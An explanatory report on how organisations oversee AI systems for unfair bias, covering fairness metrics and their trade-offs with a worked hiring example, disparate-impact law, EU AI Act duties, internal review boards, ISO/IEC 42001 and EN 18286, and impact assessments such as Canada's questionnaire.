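# How organisations oversee AI systems for unfair bias and make their purpose, limits and decisions transparent

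## What unfair bias is and why testing alone does not settle it

Companies and public bodies oversee AI systems for unfair bias by checking whether a system puts some groups of people at a disadvantage without good reason, and by changing, restricting or stopping it if it does. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, written by a group of expert advisers and published in April 2019, recommended such oversight to counter bias that enters while developers are building a system. The guidelines said organisations could put in place "oversight processes to analyse and address the system's purpose, constraints, requirements and decisions", and should do so clearly and transparently. They set out seven requirements for AI, including human oversight, transparency and the avoidance of unfair bias, but had no legal force. In July 2020 the same experts published a checklist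 that developers and users of AI could work through themselves.

An oversight process is a set procedure by which named people examine an AI system and can require changes, restrict it or stop it. The experts wanted these people to examine the system's purpose, constraints, requirements and decisions. Suppose an employer buys software that reads job applications and passes some of them to a recruiter, who invites those applicants to interview. The software's purpose is to choose whom to interview for one kind of job, not to set pay or predict who will resign. Its constraints are limits on the system, such as a ban on using applicants' ages or a maximum gap between the shares of men and women that it passes. Its requirements are what it has to achieve, such as finding at least 80% of the qualified applicants. Its decisions are whether it passed or turned down each applicant, and on what grounds.

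European law has since made part of this compulsory. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. In the example, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The Act also defines a system's intended purpose. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, this is the use that the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. The provider's sales materials help establish this purpose, as does the technical documentation.

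The Act's main duties on bias concern high-risk systems, which include those for certain sensitive uses and those in certain products already subject to safety law. According to the National Law Review, the sensitive uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, moved the date for stand-alone systems such as the hiring software from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for systems in products such as medical devices. According to its preamble, this was because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment also allows more organisations to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where they strictly need it to detect and correct bias, but it creates no new duty to look for bias, as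 the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes.

### How bias enters a system

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) traces harm to six points between collecting the data and using the finished model. People often blame unfair results on "biased data", a phrase Suresh and Guttag considered too broad to help anyone repair a system.

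Some unfair bias does come from the data. A dataset can be accurate and still reflect a pattern that an organisation does not want to reproduce. In 2018 women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies, so an image search for "CEO" in which 5% of the results were women would have been accurate, but Google changed its results to show a higher proportion of women. Other datasets contain too little data about some groups. About 45% of the photographs in ImageNet, a widely used collection for training image recognition, came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and a model trained on it was worse at recognising a bridegroom in pictures from India or Pakistan. Even a representative sample may contain too few examples of a group that makes up 5% of the population.

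The choice of what to predict can cause harm that more data will not fix. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's. She collects more pictures of women and the detector improves. Her colleague's model for predicting which job candidates are suitable rates women lower, and collecting more examples of women does not help. The model is trained on people's ratings of earlier candidates, so it learns the raters' opinions, and more ratings from the same source contain the same prejudice. Developers commonly use similar stand-ins, such as arrests for crime and painkiller prescriptions for pain.

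Bias can also enter through model design. A single model fitted to groups with different patterns may be inaccurate for some of them, a particular risk in medicine, where men and women with similar conditions can show different symptoms. Developers also choose the test data, and they will learn little about errors that affect older applicants from a test set that includes few of them. Finally, bias can arise in use, such as when a judge interprets a risk score in a way the developers never modelled, or an employer applies software built for one labour market in another.

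Reviewers cannot always tell from the data which of these has happened. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) explains that the diagnosis depends on a prior assumption about whether the groups are equal. If women in a hiring dataset have lower ratings than men, a reviewer who assumes the two groups are equally able will doubt the ratings. Another reviewer may accept the ratings as accurate and look for the cause in schooling or earlier employment. The two reviewers would recommend different fixes.

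### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact, much as European law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Disparate treatment means basing a decision about a person on a protected characteristic, a trait such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law forbids discrimination. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The law firm Taft's *Executive Order 14281* gives the example of requiring a high-school diploma for a job, which excludes more people from groups in which fewer have diplomas. The US Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and Congress added it to Title VII, the federal law on discrimination at work, in 1991, according to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive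 Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*.

The boundary is harder to see with software. An employer might try to rule out disparate treatment by deleting sex from the data, but other inputs can act as proxies for it. The model may then treat the groups differently without producing a gap in results. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a model that favours a group on one input and penalises it on another. The two effects cancel out, so the group's overall selection rate looks normal, and an employer who compared only selection rates would miss the difference in treatment. To detect it, Ferrara and his co-authors calculate how much each input contributed to each decision, then train a second model to predict people's protected characteristic from those contributions alone. If the predictions are better than chance, the original model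 is treating the groups differently.

### Four fairness metrics and a worked example

A fairness metric is a number that compares a system's results or errors across groups. For the hiring software, four common tests are:

- equal selection rates: the software passes the same share of each group;
- equal true-positive rates: among qualified applicants, it passes the same share of each group;
- equal false-positive rates: among unqualified applicants, it passes the same share of each group;
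- equal precision: among the applicants it passes, the same share of each group is qualified.

Selection rates are the easiest to compare, because nobody has to know who was really qualified. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026), a paper from the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, gives this as the reason many legal and professional frameworks rely on selection rates. It cites the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose assessment framework calls for such a comparison when an organisation uses profiling to pick out people for closer investigation.

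Now suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, A and B. In A, 60 of them are qualified, compared with 30 in B. These shares are the groups' base rates. The software passes 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in both groups. It therefore passes 52 people from A (48 qualified and 4 unqualified) and 31 from B (24 qualified and 7 unqualified).

A qualified applicant has the same chance of an interview in either group, and so does an unqualified one. Yet the selection rate is 52% for group A and 31% for group B. B's rate is about 60% of A's, well under the 80% that US employment guidelines have treated as a warning sign. Precision also differs. Of the 52 people passed from A, 48 (92%) are qualified, compared with 24 of the 31 (77%) from B. A recruiter who noticed this would have reason to trust a pass less for an applicant from B.

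The employer could try to close one of these gaps. The table shows what happens to the others with the same 200 applicants.

| Adjustment | Passed, A and B | True-positive rate, A and B | False-positive rate, A and B | Precision, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal error rates) | 52 and 31 | 80% and 80% | 10% and 10% | 92% and 77% |
| Pass more unqualified people from B | 52 and 52 | 80% and 80% | 10% and 40% | 92% and 46% |
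| Pass fewer qualified people from A | 31 and 31 | 45% and 80% | 10% and 10% | 87% and 77% |
| Pass fewer unqualified people from B | 52 and 26 | 80% and 80% | 10% and 3% | 92% and 92% |

Equal selection has a drawback whichever way the employer achieves it. If the employer selects 52 people from B, at least 22 of them must be unqualified, since B has only 30 qualified applicants. If the employer instead reduces A's number to 31, more than half of A's qualified applicants miss an interview, compared with a fifth of B's. Equal precision does not harm B's qualified applicants in this example, but it widens the gap in selection.

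### Why the metrics conflict

The conflict follows from simple algebra. Write *p* for a group's base rate, TPR for its true-positive rate and FPR for its false-positive rate. The group's selection rate is then

*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR.

For A this gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52, and for B it gives 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. If both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, the difference between their selection rates is the difference between their base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). Bargh and colleagues use this to show that equal error rates and equal selection rates can occur together only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. In the second case, the software passes qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, so it is no better than a lottery. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows a related result: when base rates differ, removing all information about group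 membership from a model's inputs, both overall and among people with the same outcome, removes everything that helps prediction.

Precision obeys a similar rule. It equals the number of qualified people passed divided by everyone passed, and rearranging that fraction gives

FPR = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × TPR.

Two groups with equal precision and equal true-positive rates but different base rates must therefore have different false-positive rates, unless the software passes no unqualified applicants. Moving the pass mark does not remove the disparity. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulated a score for two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. Each score meant nearly the same thing for both groups, yet their error rates differed at every pass mark.

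*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves the general version for systems that give people a probability instead of a yes or no. The first of its three conditions, calibration within groups, requires that if people receive a score of 70%, for example, about 70% of them in each group turn out to have the property in question. The second requires that people who have the property receive the same average score in each group, and the third requires the same for people who lack it. A system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a panel of human recruiters.

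This research grew out of a public argument about COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk that a criminal defendant will offend again. Journalists had found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants higher-risk more often than white defendants, and white defendants lower-risk more often than Black defendants. Defenders of the tool replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Both findings could be right, because the groups had different recorded rates of reoffending.

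All these calculations depend on knowing who is qualified. For some decisions there is a reasonably objective record: a bank can see whether a borrower repaid. Past hiring decisions are much weaker evidence, and Bargh and colleagues warn against treating them as the truth. Errors in those decisions can greatly distort the test results. Suppose that earlier raters in the example wrongly marked 20 qualified members of B as unqualified, and that the software passes 10% of them, the same rate as for everyone else marked unqualified. B then has 50 qualified applicants, of whom the software passes 26. Its real true-positive rate for B is 52%, although the rate measured in the test is 80%.

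Adjusting the data can hide such a problem without removing it. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites an experiment by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data so that the groups had equal base rates. The usual metrics then seemed to show parity, but a comparison with data from audit studies still showed a disparity of about 10%. In audit studies, researchers typically send employers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent group.

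### Equal treatment or limits on unequal outcomes

Even if the labels are right and B has half as many qualified applicants, people still disagree about whether the 52 and the 31 are unfair.

On one view, fairness means equal treatment. An employer should apply the same standard to everyone and accept whatever numbers result. The US government has taken this position since April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. The order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, promises "equality of opportunity, not equal outcomes" and says the law should treat people as individuals. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) argues that liability for disparate impact forces organisations to rebalance results along racial lines, which equal treatment forbids. In June 2026 the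 Justice Department applied this reasoning to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination. According to HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026), the department's opinion was that the EEOC's traditional approach may pressure employers to consider race to avoid claims.

Fairness software can equalise error rates by setting a separate pass mark for each group, a method that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes. Group membership then decides the result for an applicant whose score falls between the marks, which is disparate treatment.

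On the opposing view, a uniform rule can itself be unfair if it passes on earlier disadvantages that have little to do with the job, and an organisation that uses such a rule should have to justify it. The trade publication Carrier Management (2025) credits disparate-impact law with helping to stop practices that kept minorities, women, older people and people with disabilities from jobs, loans or equal pay. The argument has particular weight for AI because a statistical model has no motive for a court to examine. Bradford Kelley, a lawyer and former chief counsel to a Republican member of the EEOC, told the publication that discrimination in AI systems is more likely to take the form of disparate impact. *Trump’s Executive Order*, a reply from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil-rights groups, contends that the order fundamentally misunderstands the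 law.

The two sides are close on some cases. The objection to racial rebalancing is strong against quotas and separate pass marks, but much weaker against an employer who drops an unnecessary diploma requirement, because the new rule still treats every applicant alike. Disparate-impact law does not require equal numbers, and an employer can defend a gap by showing that the rule measures something the job needs. The two sides still disagree about whether, when a gap appears, the employer should have to justify the rule or the applicant should have to show that somebody intended to discriminate.

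The legal position for employers in the United States is unsettled. Title VII still prohibits both disparate treatment and disparate impact, and the National Law Review stresses that it covers AI hiring tools. However, National Law Review's *Beyond the EEOC* (2026) reports that the agency has shifted its focus from disparate impact to disparate treatment, while eight states, including California, Illinois and New York, have kept or expanded liability for disparate impact. DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition* connects recent laws in four states with growing concern about algorithmic discrimination. *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (Maurer, 2026) cites experts who advise employers to keep testing for adverse impact.

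### What a test leaves undecided

A fairness tool can calculate every figure in the table above, but somebody with authority over the system has to choose the metric, decide how large a gap is tolerable and define the system's purpose.

The right metric depends on what the result leads to. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* compares three situations. When a screening test leads only to a second look, the serious mistake is missing someone, so equal false-negative rates (the share of true cases that the test misses) may matter most. When the result is detention, each false positive means the authorities lock up someone who would have committed no offence, so equal false-positive rates matter more. A doctor who applies one threshold to all patients' scores needs calibration, because otherwise the same score would mean different things for different patients. The hiring software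 resembles the screening test if a pass leads to an interview, and less so if the employer makes offers based on the pass alone. Whichever metric the employer picks, a report that contains only that one will not show the resulting disparities on the others.

The mathematics also doesn't determine how large a gap between groups is acceptable. The 80% level for selection rates is a convention that grew out of US employment guidelines, and the European standard on bias is still a draft. Allowing larger gaps does not remove the conflict either. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which a system can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. Here the base rates are 60% and 30% and the software misses a fifth of the qualified applicants, so the employer has to decide which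 gap to accept.

Purpose comes before both of these choices because it determines who counts as qualified. If the employer wants people who can do the job on their first day, the base rates may well be 60% and 30%. If it is prepared to train recruits for three months, 70 applicants from A and 60 from B might qualify, and every error rate in the table would have to be recalculated, even though the software and the applicants were the same. An engineer can run the test under both definitions, but the company's managers have to decide whether to pay for the training.

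## Who inside an organisation oversees bias, and with what powers

In a small firm, the chief executive may both review the hiring software and decide whether to sell it when it selects 52% of applicants from one group and 31% from another. Larger organisations divide this work among several people and committees. If none of them has the power to act on a worrying test result, the problem may go uncorrected.

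### The three lines

The product team designs the software, chooses its data and runs the early tests. An accountable executive answers for the organisation's overall use of AI. *Designing AI Governance Structures* (Spink and Davis, 2025), a guide from the University of Technology Sydney, recommends giving this job to someone at the top level, such as the chief risk officer. A separate unit, often in the risk or legal department, checks the product team's work. Many organisations also have a review board that examines AI projects and advises on them or approves them. Internal audit checks whether everyone follows the organisation's procedures. The directors set the organisation's priorities, oversee its risks and can replace its executives.

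Banks and other regulated firms organise much of this work into three lines: the teams that build systems manage their risks, a separate unit checks those teams, and internal audit checks both. The lines are separate because people tend to be too optimistic about their own projects. Spink and Davis therefore advise against letting a product team be the only approver of its own system, and they see a similar conflict of interest when an IT department both installs AI and oversees it.

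A review board has no fixed place in the three lines. Some banks staff theirs with risk officers from the checking unit, while other organisations choose members from across the business. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier point out in *How to design an AI ethics board* that many directors work part-time and depend on what management tells them, so they need an independent ally inside the company. Internal audit can fill this role, and a review board that can communicate directly with the directors can give them another source of information.

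Organisations that don't create a new body usually give the work to an existing department. Spink and Davis cite a 2025 survey by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, in which the most common choices were privacy (22%), legal and compliance (22%), IT (17%) and data governance (10%). None of these departments is an obvious choice for overseeing bias. A privacy team, for example, knows how to assess risks to personal data, but it may have nobody who can interpret a difference in error rates or judge whether it would be legally justified.

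### One project from submission to appeal

Suppose a product manager at the software company wants to release the hiring software. She enters it in a central register and submits its purpose, constraints and test results. Every AI project has to go through this register so that none goes unreviewed.

The checking unit first sorts the project by risk. In the arrangement Spink and Davis describe for large organisations, business units approve low- and medium-risk uses themselves and send high-risk ones to a central body. The rules for referring a project to that body have to be explicit, and might cover sensitive data, serious harm to customers or the automation of significant decisions. The hiring software affects who gets an interview, so it goes to the review board.

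Before the board meets, the checking unit repeats the product team's tests and looks for weaknesses, such as past hiring decisions that are poor evidence of who was qualified. It sends its report to the board, which must decide whether equal error rates are enough when selection rates still differ. The board might approve the software, send it back for more work, refuse it, or approve it on conditions, for example that a recruiter also reads the applications the software rejected.

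The effect of a refusal depends on the board's written charter. If the board only advises, the product manager can release the software anyway. If its decisions are binding, she can appeal to the accountable executive, who may take the hardest cases to the directors. Spink and Davis recommend that the charter set out the board's decision rights and this appeal route. The appeal is a weak check if the executive who hears it is also responsible for the sales target. It is stronger if the executive must give written reasons for overruling the board, because internal audit can read them later.

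The employer that buys the software needs its own procedure, in which the human-resources department submits the project. The employer starts with less information than the developer because it did not build the system and may not receive the test data.

### Eight review boards compared

In *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) give the first detailed account of how such boards work. Between July and September 2023 they interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science: eight in industry and three each in universities, government and nonprofit organisations. They chose technical contributors over managers and marketing staff, who might know a company's policy without having worked under it. They recruited some interviewees at a conference on fairness and accountability, so the sample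 probably includes more people interested in the subject than a random sample would.

Eight of the 17 people had a review board at their organisation, including everyone from health and both people from finance. The table shows how the boards differed.

| Sector | Members | What the board reviews | When it works | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Privacy officers, researchers, industry and nonprofit representatives | Projects according to risk | Quarterly | Advises only |
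| Technology | At least one technical and one sociotechnical member | Documentation | As releases require | Advises only |
| Health | One-third from leadership | Everything | As releases require | Majority vote |
| Health | Experts in ethics, privacy, security, law, operations and clinical care | Documentation | Monthly | Unanimous vote |
| Health | A regulatory expert, a biostatistician and an operational leader, with others as needed | Everything | Monthly, and between meetings as releases require | Co-chairs decide |
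| Health | Clinicians | Projects whose developers ask for review | By correspondence | Advises only |
| Finance (two boards) | Model risk officers, with data scientists as needed | Everything, in depth according to risk | By correspondence | Consensus approval |

Five of the eight boards could stop a project. The other three could only advise, and one of those reviewed a project only if its developers asked. Voluntary review is likely to miss the teams that most need it, because a developer who hasn't thought about bias has no reason to request one. The boards covered AI risks in general, and only one interviewee mentioned a specialist in unequal treatment, a health-equity expert whom the board called in when needed.

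Boards varied in how quickly they gave approval, as well as in their powers. An interviewee in finance said that low-risk approvals could be almost instant and that complex ones took two weeks to a month. In one health organisation, approval for a tool that worked with electronic patient records could take more than a year, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each. Several interviewees wanted the board to be involved from the planning stage. A board that first sees the hiring software a week before release will find it much harder to ask for a different definition of a qualified applicant than for a different pass mark.

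Five boards relied on volunteers. Two interviewees reported more volunteers than their boards needed, while another had trouble getting members to contribute on time because they put their main jobs first. The remaining three boards made membership part of certain jobs, and the interviewees who described them generally approved.

Hospitals and universities have institutional review boards, which protect people who take part in research. No interviewee thought these were enough to oversee AI. The boards cover only research, often exempt projects that use existing data, and were not designed to follow a system for years after its release. Four interviewees reported that a single official, such as a chief AI officer, could approve systems. This made decisions quick and responsibility clear, but interviewees worried about overwork, conflicts of interest and disruption when the official left.

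Ten of the 17 interviewees said that integration with the organisation's existing procedures helps internal oversight succeed. The finance boards had an advantage here, because banks were reviewing statistical models long before they called them AI. Six interviewees credited support from senior leaders, and six credited developers who were receptive to review. The most common obstacle, which 13 interviewees raised, was tension with profit. Seven of them said people in their organisations saw oversight as losing money because it slowed development.

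These are opinions about what works. Some boards counted reviews or approvals, but no interviewee could give a threshold for success, and Hadley and colleagues did not measure whether systems became less biased after review.

### How common these bodies are

Spink and Davis report that 55% of 1,808 respondents to a 2024 Gartner survey said their organisation had a dedicated body for AI, as did 39% of 670 respondents to an IAPP survey and 33% of 418 Australian organisations in the Responsible AI Index 2025. The share across the whole economy is probably much lower, because 98% of Australian businesses are small or medium-sized and rarely have the staff for a committee. In the Australian index, 77% of organisations rated themselves capable of building responsible AI systems, but only 25% had clearly made someone responsible for doing so.

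The IAPP also found that organisations with a committee had fewer problems when developing AI. This is weak evidence that the committees caused the difference, since an organisation that can afford a committee can usually afford better engineers and lawyers too. A 2024 review by Australia's financial regulator examined 624 uses of AI at 23 firms and found that the more mature firms had centralised oversight, often with a dedicated committee. This is also weak evidence that such oversight helps, because the review treated it as a sign of maturity.

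According to Spink and Davis, the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca has an AI Resolution Board that reviews and approves high-risk uses. A separate Responsible AI Consultancy Service gives ethical guidance to teams that want it, so teams can ask difficult questions early without starting a formal review. The Australian Taxation Office first made its existing risk and strategy committees responsible for AI, then decided that it needed stronger arrangements and added a Data and Analytics Governance Committee. Spink and Davis don't report how many projects the board or the new committee has changed or refused, which would be the best evidence of their influence.

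Central approval keeps standards consistent but can cause delays as an organisation adopts more AI. Local approval is faster, and the people deciding know the work better, but two departments may tolerate different gaps between groups in similar systems. Spink and Davis favour central approval of high-risk uses and local approval of the rest.

### What the management standards require

Two standards make some of this a formal requirement. ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO/IEC, 2023), an international standard for any organisation that provides or uses AI, requires top management to assign responsibilities and authority for the relevant roles and to supply the necessary resources. Someone must be responsible for reporting to top management on how well the oversight system performs. The organisation must also set criteria that distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risks, and designated managers must approve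 the plan for treating risks and any risk that remains afterwards.

If the software company followed this standard and treated the gap between 52 and 31 as a remaining risk, a designated manager would have to accept that risk before release. The standard sets no maximum for the gap that manager may accept. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, organisations also choose their safeguards from 38 reference controls and have to justify any they leave out.

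EN 18286 is narrower and has more legal weight. It sets out a quality management system, the procedures and responsibilities a provider uses to make sure its AI systems comply with the AI Act. In *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC announced it as the first published standard to support the Act. The European Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal in October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Because of this citation, regulators will presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the Act's quality management requirements in Article 17. Regulators can still challenge that presumption, and providers may choose another way to comply.

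CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft standard, *prEN 18286*, would require a provider to define responsibilities and decision-making authority for every AI system the standard covers. The provider would also have to make one specific role responsible for overseeing risk management and approving risk controls. It could hire outsiders to do the work but would remain responsible for it. In the hiring example, the company would have to be able to tell an inspector who approved the safeguards for that product.

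Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) distinguish the two standards in *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, a presentation from the certification company BSI. ISO/IEC 42001 concerns whether an organisation governs AI responsibly, while EN 18286 concerns whether each of a provider's systems complies with the Act throughout its life. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is therefore not evidence about a particular product. According to adamleonsmith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the Act, and the EU developed its own standard instead.

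Neither standard requires a review board in its clauses on roles. A provider could satisfy those clauses with one competent manager who has the authority to refuse. EN 18286 applies only to providers, so the employer that uses the hiring software would have to rely on ISO/IEC 42001 or its own rules.

### The objection that these bodies are symbolic

Critics argue that an organisation can set up a board and publish its principles without changing what it does. In the study by Hadley and colleagues, four of the 17 interviewees, who work under such arrangements themselves, also said oversight could become marketing or a performance without substance. Hadley and colleagues also note that several large technology companies announced responsible-AI teams with fanfare and later dismantled them.

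Schuett and colleagues describe two well-known failures. Google closed its external advisory council on AI a week after announcing it, following protests about some of its members, so the council had no time to affect any product. The ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, lasted three years. In 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine of its eleven members resigned. Axon later set up a new group to comment on a limited number of products. The Axon case supports the critics more strongly, because the board was well established and the company still bypassed it on a product that plainly raised ethical questions.

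Both bodies consisted of outsiders, and neither case involved a fairness test. Interviews with developers are better evidence about bias in ordinary projects. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 software practitioners whose work covered 23 countries. Teams tried to improve fairness, for example by cleaning and rebalancing their data, but their efforts were inconsistent and poorly documented. They often ranked fairness below accuracy, deadlines and missing features. Many fairness requirements are also too vague to enforce. One example in the study requires a loan system to treat applicants fairly regardless of their financial background, but this gives developers nothing to measure, so a reviewer has no ground for refusing approval.

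*Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025), a doctoral dissertation based on interviews with nine practitioners, reports similar problems. The practitioners described their organisations' fairness programmes as fragmented, unevenly applied and often disconnected from design work. They had to defend time spent on fairness to colleagues whose targets were deadlines and budgets, and their original intentions weakened as projects went on. Several wanted outside rules such as the AI Act so that they had something firmer to cite.

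The two studies, with nine and 26 interviews, are too small to show how widespread these problems are, and neither was designed to test whether review boards work. But they suggest that an organisation can have a review board while a separate team, short of time and without an agreed definition of fairness, makes the decisions that produce bias.

Even a careful review can lose its value after approval. Erpenbach argues in *Board Oversight of AI* that a system may keep its approval while its role changes. Staff may defer to a tool approved only to aid their decisions, or use a program approved for summarising documents to rank them. A supplier's update may also change how the system behaves without prompting a new review. Erpenbach offers no data on how often this happens.

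### Powers, money and reporting lines

The examples so far suggest several differences between boards that can change decisions and boards that cannot, but nobody has compared enough boards to say how much each difference matters.

The most obvious power is to stop a project. Six interviewees in the 2023 study named enforcing responsibility as a challenge, especially where the board could not make the final decision. Advice can still work if senior managers usually follow it, but the board then depends on their goodwill, most of all when a project is expensive and close to release.

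A veto is of little use if projects can avoid the board. Axon's board, for example, could not object in advance to a plan it had not been shown. An organisation can prevent this by refusing to release any system that is missing from the central register, and by treating supplier updates and new uses as reasons to reopen an approval, as Erpenbach recommends. The board also needs specific requirements, such as a maximum gap in true-positive rates, because a general promise to be fair is hard to enforce.

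Overseers also need money and time. One interviewee told Hadley and colleagues that staff hired with a grand vision would fail without a budget, real authority and realistic plans. Reviewers with another job will tend to read the product team's summary and may not have time to ask for results broken down by age or disability. The checking unit needs engineers who can rerun a test, or the board will have to trust the team it is supposed to check.

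An ethics board's reporting line affects what happens when it disagrees with a powerful executive. Schuett and colleagues, writing about large-scale accidents and misuse rather than bias, suggest giving the ethics board direct access to the company's directors, ideally to their risk committee. The directors then don't have to rely on the executive who wants to release a system for an account of the board's objection. However, an ethics board usually cannot force directors to act, and those who care mainly about profit may ignore it.

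A board that must approve every project can delay harmless ones, and developers may come to see it as bureaucracy, a problem that seven of the 17 interviewees mentioned. Schuett and colleagues add that other teams may assess risks less carefully if they expect the board to catch mistakes. Sorting projects by risk reduces the delay, as in the finance organisation that approves simple cases almost instantly. It is harder to stop teams from relying on the board, which is one reason to keep the product team responsible for bias even after the board has approved its work.

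Success is also difficult to demonstrate. A count of completed reviews doesn't show whether any of them made a difference. One health board in the 2023 study counted the problems it caught before deployment, which is a better measure, although a low number could mean either that developers were careful or that reviewers missed problems. The difficulty matters for the job security of the people who do this work. One interviewee said that responsible-AI staff were often among the first to lose their jobs, because their employers judged them on measures designed for programmers, such as code and efficiency.

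## Reviewing a system's purpose and limits before it is built or bought

Some organisations examine a proposal before anyone writes code or signs a contract, because a late review can do little about what a system predicts. They usually do this with an impact assessment, a written analysis of whom a system may harm and what the organisation will do about it. According to *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), Microsoft's internal standard requires such an assessment for every AI system the company makes, with a review before development starts.

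### How a purpose can create bias before any model exists

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex illnesses. They cannot enrol everyone, so they use software to rank patients. In a 2019 study in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one widely used product, which predicted how much each patient's care would cost. The developers had left race out of the inputs, but at the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

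The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. However, health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to reach the same predicted cost. A tester who compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found little wrong, because the bias came from using cost as a measure of need.

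The researchers then trained new models on the same data. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group in the model that predicted costs and 27% in the one that predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

Predicting cost makes sense if the programme is meant to save money, but cost is a poor substitute for how sick patients are if the programme is meant to help the sickest. The health system's managers therefore have to decide what the programme is for before anyone builds the model.

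### From proposal to decision

Suppose a hospital is considering such software and has not yet chosen a supplier. The manager who wants the software starts by registering the proposal, naming the person responsible and the decision the software will influence. The entry should also describe how doctors choose patients now, so that reviewers can compare the software with current practice.

Next she states the intended purpose. The reviewers should make her separate the hospital's aim, which is to find the patients who most need extra care, from what the software will predict. If it will predict cost, they can use old records, without a model, to test whether cost is a good substitute for need. They take patients whose care cost the same last year and check whether the Black patients among them were sicker than the others.

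To rate the risk, the reviewers then consider how badly a mistake could hurt someone, whether the hospital could reverse it and how many patients the software would rank. They also identify who is affected, including patients the software passes over and people who have little in their medical records because they rarely see a doctor.

The hospital uses this analysis to set constraints and requirements. It might forbid staff to use the score to refuse treatment, and require that equally ill patients from each group have nearly the same chance of a place. The manager then consults doctors, lawyers and patients, who may know of barriers to care that do not appear in the records.

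Finally, the reviewers approve the project, restrict it or refuse it. For example, they might allow the score to be used only to prompt a doctor to examine the patient's file. Refusal makes sense if the hospital has no adequate measure of need, or if a simple rule based on diagnoses would work as well.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal government conducts much of this review through a form, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires the senior official responsible for a programme to complete the assessment and publish the results before a system goes into operation. The directive applies to systems that make or support an administrative decision about a client, such as whether to grant someone a permit or benefit. New systems have had to comply since April 2020, according to the Government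 of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

The May 2026 version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. The risk answers can add up to 169 points, including up to 55 for questions about data and up to 52 for questions about impact. The impact questions cover people's rights, health and finances, whether the department can reverse the decision, and how well the system performs for people with different personal characteristics. The safeguard answers can earn up to 77 points for measures such as consultation, checks that data are representative, audit trails and a way to challenge decisions.

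If the department earns at least 80% of the safeguard points, it deducts 15% from the risk score. The resulting score as a percentage of 169 determines the impact level. The table shows the main differences between levels in the directive's 2023 text, which the government amended in June 2025.

| Impact level | Score | Expert review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or none | 0–25% | None | May be automatic | No special approval |
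| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | May be automatic | No special approval |
| III: high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human decides | Department's deputy head |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human decides | Treasury Board |

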